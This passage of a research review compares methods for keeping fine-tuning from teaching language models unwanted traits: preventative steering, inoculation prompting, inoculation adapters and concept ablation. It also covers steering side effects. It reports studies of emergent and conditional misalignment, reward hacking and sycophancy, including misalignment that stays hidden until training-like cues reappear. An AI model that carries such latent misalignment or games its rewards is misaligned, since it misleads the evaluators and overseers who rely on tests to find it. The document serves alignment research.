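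Kaczér and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model wrote four answers to each, and a judge model gave each one up to 9.5 points for correctness and for keeping to a required format. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward of answer $g$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the four rewards are 9, 9, 1 and 1, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 4, so the first two answers get +1 and the last two get −1. Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. If all four rewards are 1, no answer is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

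| Training | Accuracy during training | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.3% |
| GRPO | 92.9% | 90.7% |
| GRPO, steering at 1 | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| GRPO, steering at 5 | 10.7% | 38.3% |
| GRPO, inoculation prompting | 78.7% | 91.0% |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.1 | 76.3% | 87.7% |
| GRPO, 5% interleaved data | 85.9% | 91.3% |

These are averages over three seeds. With steering at a coefficient of 1, the model was no better after training than before, and at 5 it was much worse. No other defence in the table reduced accuracy by a comparable amount, though stronger KL penalties did lower it, to 61.3% at a penalty of 1.0.

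The steered results had a standard deviation of about 10 points across seeds at both coefficients. The paper's tables list 100 problems in the held-out set, but the appendix text says 1,319. Even with 100 problems, a gap of 25 to 50 points is too large to be sampling error.

Kaczér and colleagues do not say whether the vector was still on when they tested the steered models. A model that fails with the vector on may still have learned some mathematics that the vector is obscuring. The figures suggest the vector was off. At a coefficient of 1, the model got nothing right in training but 66.0% right on held-out problems of the same kind, which is hard to explain if the same vector was on both times. This evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers tested the checkpoint with the highest training reward. That checkpoint may date from before the collapse, so the two accuracies may not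 describe the same weights.

### Why steering may have failed here

The paper does not establish the cause, but its figures fit some explanations better than others.

The simplest explanation is that the steered model could not write good answers, so training had nothing to reward. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem in GRPO, where comparing the answers in a group gives little useful signal if most of them are poor or alike. This explanation would account for the result at a coefficient of 1, where the score of 66.0% is almost exactly the untrained model's, as expected if the weights had hardly changed.

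A strong vector could produce such answers by making the text incoherent. In a Stanford student report, *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, Carneiro added a sycophancy vector to Qwen2.5-7B while it generated text, and the text became incoherent above a coefficient of about 3. The trait and the model were different, so the threshold may not carry over. If it does, a coefficient of 5 would ruin reinforcement learning but not harm supervised training, where the model never has to generate text with the vector on. It is less clear why a coefficient of 1 reduced training accuracy to zero.

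Another possibility is that a malicious character gives wrong answers on purpose or ignores the required format. Inoculation prompting provides a partial check, because the model trained with it was also told to be evil and still learned the mathematics. The persona alone therefore doesn't seem to block learning, unless the prompt affected the model less than the vector did.

Neither explanation accounts for the drop to 38.3% at a coefficient of 5, where training must have damaged the weights. The weights may have adapted to a large vector and then worked badly without it. Training with the vector and testing without it did no harm in the supervised tasks, but there the correct answers guided training. Training a model with a random vector, and testing each model with the vector on and off, would help distinguish these explanations.

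The experiment also doesn't test whether steering prevents a trait from developing during reinforcement learning, which is what a developer would most want to know. The mathematics data teach nothing harmful, so the experiment measures only how much steering interferes with learning the task.

### Steering that does work in reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues steered models during GRPO without harming their accuracy, but with the opposite aim of making the model acquire a trait, such as explaining things at an expert level. They sampled each group of answers at several steering strengths, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3 times a normalised vector, and gave extra reward to answers steered further towards the trait. They then updated the model with the vector off, so that it learned to write the best answers without steering.

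With Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the judged level of expertise rose from 26.3 to 64.3 and accuracy from 44.0% to 75.4%. Ordinary GRPO with a reward for expertise reached only 30.6 for expertise and 63.5% for accuracy. The researchers attribute the difference to steering producing answers that the model would rarely write by itself, which gives GRPO more varied answers to compare.

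So steering does not have to ruin reinforcement learning. The steering was gentle, some answers in each group were not steered, and the rewards within a group differed. A developer could not copy this method with an evil vector, because updating the unsteered model on evil answers would teach it to write them. Steering some answers away from the trait is more promising. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used prompts that pressed the model to agree with a wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 64.2% when they steered the model towards independent reasoning.

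A developer who steers a model in training needs to run several seeds and test an unrelated vector as a control. *Steering RL Training* (2025), which compared ways of preventing reward hacking, calls multiple seeds critical. It also found that inoculation prompting gave only modest protection, varied widely in its results and reduced performance somewhat, which is less favourable than the result of the mathematics test. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* used trait directions to divert the training updates that teach a model to cheat. The method worked in an easy environment, but it worked there with an unrelated direction too, one for vampires versus werewolves, and it failed in realistic environments.

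A model's projection onto a trait direction may also be a poor measure of what reinforcement learning has changed. Carneiro trained Qwen2.5-7B with a penalty for answers that a judge model rated as sycophantic. The judge's sycophancy score fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points in two runs, while the projection onto the sycophancy direction rose slightly. When he penalised the projection as well, it dropped by more than a standard deviation, but the judge's score did not change significantly. These are small effects in one model, but they suggest that a lower projection does not show that the behaviour has improved.

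## Other ways to keep fine-tuning from teaching a trait

Preventative steering supplies the unwanted trait as a vector during fine-tuning, which reduces how much training pushes the weights toward it. A developer can also supply the trait through a line in the training prompt or a small set of extra weights. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the trait's direction during training, which seems like the opposite approach, but it can also keep the model from learning the trait. All of these methods need a description or an example of the trait, unlike KL regularisation and interleaved safe data.

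### Inoculation prompting

Two teams, led by Tan and by Wichers, introduced inoculation prompting in 2025. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer-service transcripts in which staff flatter customers.

1. The developer adds a line such as "You are a sycophantic assistant." to the prompt of every training example.
2. The developer fine-tunes as usual. With the line in place, the model finds the flattering answers less surprising, so they change the weights less.
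3. The developer drops the line at deployment.

The method changes only text, so it works even through a commercial fine-tuning service that gives no access to activations. It has also worked in reinforcement learning, whereas preventative steering there kept a model from learning school mathematics. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who used the method in production training and cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. But the prompt can lead the model to try more of the unwanted strategies while it explores.

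Grant and colleagues compared the two methods directly, using their capital-letters test to match the strengths.

| Trait and model | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting | Capitals learned, steering | Capitals learned, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3 | 31.6 | 57.9% | 50.1% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 37.1 | 17.8 | 35.7% | 30.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0 | 60.7 | 64.9% | 40.5% |
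| Evil, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 0.9 | 96.8% | 82.7% |

Prompting did at least as well in every row, but it also blocked more of the harmless habit, so some of its lead comes from a stricter setting. The stricter setting hardly explains the result for Llama, where prompting almost eliminated the trait and the model still learned most of the capitals.

Steering was much better than prompting at removing a trait that the model already had. In Grant and colleagues' retraining experiment, steering lowered the evil score by 61 points and prompting lowered it by 0.7. A model that is already evil assigns high probability to malicious answers even without the prompt, so adding the prompt makes little difference. The steering vector moves the model further toward the trait than the training data does, so training still shifts the model away from the trait.

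The losses before training fit this account. The evil prompts lowered the average loss per token on the malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36, whereas the evil vector, at the researchers' coefficient of 2, raised it to 3.97. Removing the gradient's component along the evil direction weakened steering but had no effect on prompting. The two methods seem to change the weights in different ways, even though they look like versions of the same idea.

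Training with more prompts suppresses the trait less. The evil score after training was 1.7 with one fixed prompt, 31.6 when the researchers drew each example's prompt from a set of three, and 75.7 with a set of ten. With a single evil prompt, the model also learned almost none of the capitals. Neutral prompts and random facts did almost nothing, so the wording has to relate to the data. But a single prompt that only mentioned capitals cut the evil score by 82%. Evidently, a prompt that describes one habit can suppress another that appears beside it. One explanation is that the model still learns both habits, but as things to do when that prompt is present.

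### Conditional misalignment

*Conditional misalignment* is named for broad misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual open-ended questions. With mixtures of up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 no more than about 2%. When the researchers added a harmless instruction that resembled the format of the coding data, the rates at 90% insecure code rose to 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. Even at 20% insecure code, they were 22.3% and 31.2%.

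Training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code also failed to remove the problem. These results are a reason for caution about interleaving, which also mixes good data with bad. However, Kaczér and colleagues chose their harmless examples more carefully.

Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. It prevented misalignment on standard questions for three datasets, but restoring the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back, as did some harmless prompts with a similar form, including ones with the opposite meaning. Training on answers the model had written itself, or on answers with written reasoning, reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The interventions still lowered the rate of misaligned answers when cues were present, so they are worth using as long as the developer does not treat a test that finds no misalignment as proof that none remains.

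In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied why only some prompts bring the trait back. They inoculated Qwen2.5-7B on five harmful datasets. On average, the models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored.

For a range of prompts, the researchers recorded the model's activation just before it began to answer and measured each activation's cosine similarity to the average activation at the same point in the training examples. Prompts with more similar activations produced more misaligned answers. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in the 14-billion version, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity in the meaning of the text. When the suppressed habit was writing in capitals, the correlations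 for activation similarity rose to 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity did not help predict the behavior. A developer who looks for dangerous prompts by their wording will therefore miss some of them. The evidence is correlational, so it does not show that similar activations cause the trait to return.

It may be possible to remove the trait after fine-tuning. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained inoculated models to give the same answers with the inoculation prompt as they gave without it. Misalignment under the prompt fell to near zero in three models, and it also fell under paraphrases and indirect cues. Their test had only eight questions with five answers each, so it could miss a low rate of misalignment.

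### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk replaced the prompt with adapters, the small added weight matrices that Grant and colleagues also trained.

1. The developer trains an adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. The data can be about unrelated subjects.
2. The developer freezes this inoculation adapter, attaches a new task adapter, and trains only the task adapter on the real data. The model already shows the trait, so the task adapter has less of it to learn.
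3. The developer discards the inoculation adapter and deploys the model with the task adapter.

Unlike a steering vector, an adapter acts at many points in the model, and its effect depends on the token, so it can give the model a skill as well as a disposition. It also takes more work to make. Riché and colleagues trained most of their inoculation adapters on about 5,000 examples, many of which they had to generate.

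They also built a gated version, which can turn the inoculation adapter down where it is not useful. The adapter multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $A$, which reduces it to a short list of numbers, and then by a matrix $B$, which expands the list again. The gate scales each number in between:

$$\Delta(x) = B\,\big(g(x) \odot A x\big), \qquad g(x) = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ keeps every entry of $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The gates start at 0.5 and are trained with the task adapter, at 30 times its learning rate. A third version, the complementary-gated adapter, scales the task adapter's numbers by $1 - g(x)$, so the task adapter contributes less wherever the inoculation adapter contributes more.

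A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size worked about as well as no defence. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait gave some protection in several cases, but significantly less than one trained on the target trait. Matching the adapter's training data to the subject of the task made no significant difference, which suggests that a developer could train one adapter for malice and reuse it across many tasks.

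### Removing the direction during training

kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, described a method that blocks the unwanted concept. One way to apply it is as follows.

1. The researchers compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and find the directions along which they differ most. A person or another model reads the texts that most strongly activate each direction and picks out the directions related to the unwanted concept.
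2. They fine-tune the original model again, removing the component along those directions from the activations.
3. They stop removing it when training ends.

If the columns of $Q$ are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the method replaces the activation $\mathbf{h}$ with

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - QQ^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

With one direction, this is the ablation formula from post-hoc steering. During training it also changes the backward pass:

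$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{h}} = (I - QQ^{\top})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{\mathbf{h}}}$$

The gradient loses its component along the directions too, so training has no reason to change how much earlier layers write along them.

Kei, a reader of the post, pointed out that preventative steering adds the unwanted direction while this method removes it, yet both can work. Chen and colleagues had suggested an explanation. Ablation raises any activation that is below zero along the direction, so if a model's ordinary activations are below zero, ablation shifts them toward the trait, as preventative steering does.

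Casademunt and her colleagues tested this by separating the effect on activations from the effect on gradients. They used two models that had shown emergent misalignment, a Qwen model (A) and a Mistral model (B).

| What the researchers did during training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the directions from activations and gradients | Less misalignment | Less misalignment |
| Removed them from activations only | Nearly the full effect | No effect |
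| Removed them from gradients only | Did not work | Most of the full effect |
| Added a constant vector instead | Worked in the direction that ablation pushes | Worked in the opposite direction |

In model A, ablation seems to push the activations towards misalignment, so it works like preventative steering. In model B, it seems to push them away from misalignment, which should not help, and the benefit comes from blocking the gradient. The results fit Chen and colleagues' explanation for one model but rule it out as a general explanation. The constant vectors had to be three to five times as long as the average shift from ablation to come close to the full effect, so ablation matches steering only loosely, even in model A.

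If a developer steers away from the trait during training without modifying the gradient, the one-dimensional illustration predicts a model with a stronger trait. With training answers at a trait level of 4 and a steering coefficient of −3, the weights have to reach 7 to fit the data, and the model stays at 7 when the steering stops. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it. Each condition had only one training run.

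The result for model B is harder to reconcile with Grant and colleagues' finding that removing the gradient's evil component barely reduced the evil score. The difference may come from the training data. Grant and colleagues' model had to learn malice to fit its openly malicious training answers, and it could do so along directions the researchers had not blocked. In emergent misalignment, the model can fit the data by learning a narrow task such as writing insecure code, so blocking the easy way to learn general malice may be enough to prevent it. Casademunt similarly suggests that model B may have had no other misaligned directions that were easy to learn, but says she is still somewhat confused by the results.

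She suggests that ablation may suit cases where the model should not use a concept while it learns, such as a misleading pattern in the data. Supplying the concept may work better when it is very helpful for fitting the data, as malice may be in emergent misalignment.

### Nine comparisons

Riché and colleagues compared their adapters with preventative steering, inoculation prompting, concept ablation and KL regularisation. In each of nine setups, the training data contained both a wanted trait and an unwanted one. Testing both guards against the common mistake of concluding that a method selectively blocks the unwanted trait when it stops the model from learning anything.

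| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Writing in capitals |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
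| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Writing in capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, base model | Writing in capitals | Sycophancy |

In the fifth setup, the researchers translated a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports into French and fine-tuned Qwen on it, hoping the model would answer in French without becoming malicious. They trained the inoculation adapter on unrelated conversations that another model had rewritten to be badly misaligned.

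To average across setups, they rescaled both traits:

$$D' = \frac{D - D_0}{D_{\text{safe}} - D_0}, \qquad U' = \frac{U - U_0}{U_{\text{harmful}} - U_0}$$

$D$ and $U$ are the levels of the wanted and unwanted traits after training with a given method, and $D_0$ and $U_0$ are the original model's levels. $D_{\text{safe}}$ is the level of the wanted trait after training on clean data that shows only that trait, and $U_{\text{harmful}}$ is the level of the unwanted trait after training on the mixed data with no defence. If clean training raises the share of French answers from 0% to 90% and a method reaches 72%, its $D'$ is 0.8. If undefended training raises the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40% and the method allows 10%, its $U'$ is 0.25. The researchers limited both values to between 0 and 1 so that one extreme setup could not dominate the average.

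Among the four older methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best average trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. Concept ablation and KL regularisation did worse, though the researchers took the ablation directions from the inoculation adapter, unlike the original method. The new adapters did better still. The plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than preventative steering did. The gated adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one. The complementary-gated adapter suppressed the unwanted trait about as much as preventative steering and kept about as much of the wanted one as undefended training.

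The confidence intervals are wide, and Riché and colleagues say they cannot draw firm conclusions beyond these nine setups. The ranking also varied a lot between setups. In the four setups with emergent misalignment, they gave preventative steering an advantage by extracting vectors from three different prompts and reporting the best result, while training only one plain adapter per setup.

Their choice of coefficient may have hurt preventative steering's results. They tried 1 and 5 at a single layer, found that 5 worked better, and used it in all nine setups. Grant and colleagues' matching rule gave coefficients from 2 to 9, depending on the model and the trait. The coefficient sets the trade-off between blocking the trait and preserving task performance, so a single value probably meant too much steering in some setups and too little in others. The average is therefore weak evidence of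 how well preventative steering would work with careful tuning.

### Traits that a prompt cannot elicit

An inoculation prompt has little effect if the model cannot or will not show the trait when told to. The last three rows of the table report tests of this. A model cannot use a cipher it has never learned, a safety-trained model refuses to write hate speech, and a base model, which has had no training in following instructions, often ignores its prompt.

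The cipher shifts each letter forward in the alphabet, by seven places for the first letter of a word, eight for the second and so on, so that "oui" becomes "vcr". The researchers trained Llama on 50,000 French answers in this cipher, hoping it would learn to answer in French without learning to encode. With any of the three inoculation adapters, the model learned to write plain French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw an unencoded French word in training. Inoculation prompting did not prevent it from learning the cipher.

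Preventative steering worked in two of the three setups, suppressing the cipher and the hate speech. It did not reduce sycophancy in the base model, which only the inoculation adapters partially reduced.

Its success with the cipher is surprising, because the usual way to extract a vector also starts with a prompt that elicits the trait. Too few answers passed the usual filter in these setups, so Riché and colleagues used the 100 pairs of answers with the largest difference in trait score for each pair of prompts. The resulting vector could hardly have contained the cipher's rules, since the model did not know them. Perhaps it represented something cruder, such as writing scrambled text, and that was enough to keep the model from learning the cipher. Even without a defense, the model learned the cipher poorly, scoring only a little above 0.20 out of 1 for the quality of its decoded French,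 so there was little learning to prevent.

### Whether preventative steering leaves the trait behind a cue

Riché and colleagues also looked for conditional misalignment and similar effects in three of their setups by testing each model with prompts that should not elicit the unwanted trait but shared a subject, a form or some words with the training. After inoculation prompting, such prompts often brought the trait back. They found no new triggers after training with the plain adapter, a few weak ones with the gated adapter, and several clear ones with the complementary-gated adapter.

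An automated search in two setups supported this. An auditing model held 20 ten-turn conversations with each trained model, and the researchers then tested every trained model on the most harmful prompts found in any of the conversations. These prompts did not make models trained with the plain or gated adapter significantly more misaligned than the original model. None of the methods protected against a prompt that openly requested the trait.

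Riché and colleagues give a reason to expect this advantage. A user can type something that resembles an inoculation prompt, but cannot reattach an adapter that the developer has deleted. The same argument applies to a steering vector. However, deletion alone is not enough, because the complementary-gated version still left clear triggers even though the developer deletes its adapter and gates too.

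There is little direct evidence on preventative steering. Riché and colleagues included it in an extended version of the test and write that "Conclusions are similar", but they do not discuss its result separately. They could mean that preventative steering left few triggers, or only that adding it did not change their overall conclusions. No other published experiment appears to test the question directly.

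Grant and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Their steered model was much less evil when they changed the system prompt from the one used in training. The same change lowered the inoculated model's score from 31.6 to 1.2. A model trained with a random vector lost only 5.3 points, about as much as an undefended one. So when either defence works, the remaining trait seems to depend on the training context, and an ordinary system prompt can trigger it. Stronger steering leaves less of the trait to trigger, but it also blocks more of the harmless learning.

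The two defences may still change the model in different ways. After training, the inoculated model's activations were slightly further towards the evil end of the direction than the original model's, while the steered model's had moved away from it.

A proper test would have to allow for the effect of each prompt on the original model. Riché and colleagues suggest the measure

$$S = \big[U_P^{\text{trained}} - U_N^{\text{trained}}\big] - \big[U_P^{\text{original}} - U_N^{\text{original}}\big]$$

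where $U$ is the level of the unwanted trait, $P$ is the prompt under test and $N$ is a neutral prompt. In the one-dimensional illustration, a steered model might end at a trait level of 1, and a prompt that adds 3 would take it to 4, the full strength of the training data. But the same prompt would take the original model from 0 to 3, so $S$ is zero and the training has left no hidden trigger. A real network could respond more strongly to the prompt after training than before it, which would make $S$ positive.

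The findings of Kwon and colleagues suggest that a trait may return when the activations resemble those in training. The first prompts to try on a model steered during training are therefore those that push its activations along the trait direction, as the vector did. A developer could also turn the vector back on and see how the model behaves. If the trait returned, the repair that Gautam and colleagues used might also work with the vector in place of the inoculation prompt.

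## Effects of steering on capabilities and other traits

A developer who steers a model away from sycophancy usually wants the rest of its behaviour to stay the same. Nearly all the evidence on whether it does comes from post-hoc steering, so researchers know much less about how preventative steering affects other traits.

### The cross-effect matrix

Most studies of side effects check a few hand-picked measures. Ong and colleagues instead measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects all the others, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours come from seven areas of use, including coding, tutoring and safety. They include using analogies, asking clarifying questions and detecting harmful intent.

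The results form a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. One entry, for example, is the effect of steering initiative on humour.

1. They steer the model along the initiative direction at five evenly spaced coefficients, within the range that leaves the text intact, and generate four answers to a prompt at each.
2. A judge model scores the 20 answers for humour, from 1 to 4.
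3. They fit a straight line to the scores. Its slope is the change in humour per unit of coefficient.
4. They repeat this for 96 prompts, 16 from each of six kinds of conversation, and average the slopes.
5. They multiply the average slope by the width of the coefficient range, which gives the total change in score from one end to the other.

With $\alpha$ for the coefficient and $s$ for the score, the slope for one prompt is

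$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})\,s}{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})^2}$$

Suppose the coefficients are −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04, and the average humour scores are 2.0, 2.2, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 0.018 / 0.004 = 4.5. The coefficients span 0.08, so the effect is 4.5 × 0.08 = 0.36 points.

For each of the 67 behaviours, the matrix required 20 steered answers to each of 96 prompts, or about 128,000 answers per model in total. The judge scored every answer for all the behaviours.

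Steering one behaviour often changed others. Among steered behaviours with a working direction, 33% to 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, depending on the model, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. Steering Gemma-3-4B on initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering it on harmful-intent detection changed 9.

Many of these effects are small. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, measured from the strongest push away from a behaviour to the strongest push towards it. Pushing the unsteered model in one direction would change the score by about half as much. But some effects are large. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards explaining the policy behind a refusal raised its initiative score by 1.09 points, and in the other two models a tenth of the significant effects exceeded about 0.76 points.

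Noise doesn't explain these results. In a small control test, a random direction changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient. Matrices built separately from two halves of the prompts also ranked the effects similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. The judge is a bigger concern because its scores agreed unevenly with a human rater's.

### Elaborate and terse answers

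About 64% of the variance in the matrix of side effects lies along a single axis from elaborate to terse. Initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation in stages are at the elaborate end, and punchy writing and minimal answers are at the terse end. Steering towards one of the elaborate behaviours therefore tends to increase the others.

Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so the axis reflects more than the number of words. The pattern is also much weaker without steering. When Ong and colleagues scored ordinary answers for the same behaviours, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance, so overlap between the behaviours on the list cannot account for most of the pattern seen under steering.

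The axis accounts for most of the total size of the effects, but about half of the individual side effects are due more to something else. In the Gemma models, most of the effects on safety behaviours lie outside the axis, while in Qwen more of them lie along it. Checking whether answers have become longer or more detailed might therefore give some warning of safety side effects in Qwen, but would miss most of them in Gemma.

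### Asymmetric effects

Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer has room for caveats, while a model that keeps admitting doubt might stop before it has covered the subject.

This kind of asymmetry was fairly common. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Nearly all of these pairs passed a stricter test in the Gemma models, as did 46 of 53 in Qwen.

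Developers often try to anticipate side effects by comparing trait directions. If the direction for concision has a high cosine similarity to the direction for rudeness, they might expect a more concise model to be ruder. But cosine similarity does not depend on the order of the vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j) = \cos(\mathbf{v}_j, \mathbf{v}_i)$$

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it predicts the same effect of thoroughness on uncertainty as of uncertainty on thoroughness, and one of these predictions has to be wrong. On behaviours not used to fit the prediction, plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in the effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. The best version also differed between models, so a developer would need to measure the side effects first to know which one to use.

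The similarity between two trait vectors can also be a poor predictor of the size of a side effect. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a correlation of 0.60. Steering along the nervous vector raised the nervous score by 83.8 points and the careless score by 15.4. If the side effect had been proportional to the correlation, the careless score would have risen by about 50.

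### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues also developed a way to forecast side effects from unsteered answers, using two linear predictors. A matrix $W$ predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation at the steered layer. For each measured behaviour, a probe $\mathbf{r}$ predicts the judge's score from the later activation. In Gemma-3-4B, the steered layer is 16 and the later one is 20.

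To forecast the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$, they use $W$ to carry the steering direction forward and then compare it with the probe:

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W\mathbf{v}_i) \cdot \mathbf{r}_j$$

Suppose the steering direction is $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0)$, the matrix carries it to $W\mathbf{v} = (0.8, 0.5)$, and the probe is $\mathbf{r} = (-0.2, 1)$. The forecast is

$$0.8 \times (-0.2) + 0.5 \times 1 = +0.34$$

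so steering should increase the measured behaviour. Comparing the original direction with the probe would give 1 × (−0.2) + 0 × 1 = −0.2, which predicts a decrease. The difference comes from the layers in between, which turn part of the push towards the second number, where the probe has most of its weight.

The forecast can also change when the steered and measured behaviours are swapped, because it represents the steered behaviour by the vector that produces it and the measured behaviour by the probe that detects it. Fitting the forecast required between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, compared with the 128,000 steered answers used to build the matrix.

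The forecast was tested on behaviours whose measured effects had been held back. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

Plain cosine similarity did almost as well on this test. In the three models, it got the sign right for 66%, 75% and 67% of the top tenth of its own predictions, compared with 68%, 78% and 71% for the forecast. These differences were within the margin of error. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it predicts the same sign in both directions, but it can still be right most of the time because when two behaviours affect each other, both effects usually have the same sign.

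The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a new steering direction. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably, and the correlations were lower across all 67. Unlike cosine similarity, the forecast also works for behaviours with no usable steering direction.

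The forecast is much worse at finding the largest effects. The top tenth of its predictions included only about a fifth of them. How much a behaviour changes depends mostly on the behaviour itself, because some respond to almost any steering. Ranking behaviours by their average response to other directions found the largest effects more often, but this requires existing measurements of those responses. A developer could use the forecast to help decide what to test first, but a small predicted effect is a poor reason to skip a test.

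### Steering two traits at once

A developer who wants a model to be both less sycophantic and more humorous may add two vectors. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. They steered towards both traits at layer 20, each with a coefficient of 2.5, and compared each trait's score with its best score when steered alone.

Default traits were those already strong in the unsteered model, while steerable traits were those that were weaker until the steering vector was added. A pair of traits counted as preserved if both scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither lost more than 20 points.

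| Pair | Both preserved | One dominated | Both fell by more than 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two default traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One default, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

When two steerable traits were combined, both kept their strength in only 35 of 120 pairs. Pairs with a default trait did better, perhaps because that trait does not depend on an added vector and so is harder to disrupt.

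Some of the 40 failures may have causes other than a conflict between traits. Adding two vectors of equal length at right angles produces a vector about 1.4 times as long as either one, and a push that strong might by itself weaken both traits. The researchers did not test a trait vector together with a random one, which would have helped separate these causes. Their list also includes near opposites, such as optimistic and sombre, which are hard to express in the same answer.

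Steering with even one vector can greatly change several traits. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B along directions for the Big Five, a standard set of human personality traits. A judge model rated each trait from 1 to 5. The table gives the difference in Llama's ratings between steering up and steering down, first with the original vectors and then with vectors adjusted to be at right angles to each other.

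| Steered trait | Change in it | Largest change in another trait | Change in it, adjusted | Largest change in another trait, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
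| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

With the original vectors, steering openness changed neuroticism more than it changed openness. Making the vectors orthogonal did not fix this, even though it reduced their cosine similarity to zero.

One reason, suggested by the forecasting example, is that vectors at right angles at one layer can overlap again at a later layer. Suppose the layers in between map (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.5) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.8). The cosine between the two vectors then rises from 0 to about 0.9. The traits may also overlap in meaning. An anxious answer can read as less agreeable, and in that case no change to the vectors would fully separate the two scores.

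The adjustment also seemed to make the text less fluent. For openness, the fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when the trait was steered up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when it was steered down, although the starting scores come from an earlier paper by the same group. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the overlap between the vectors includes something the model needs to write fluently.

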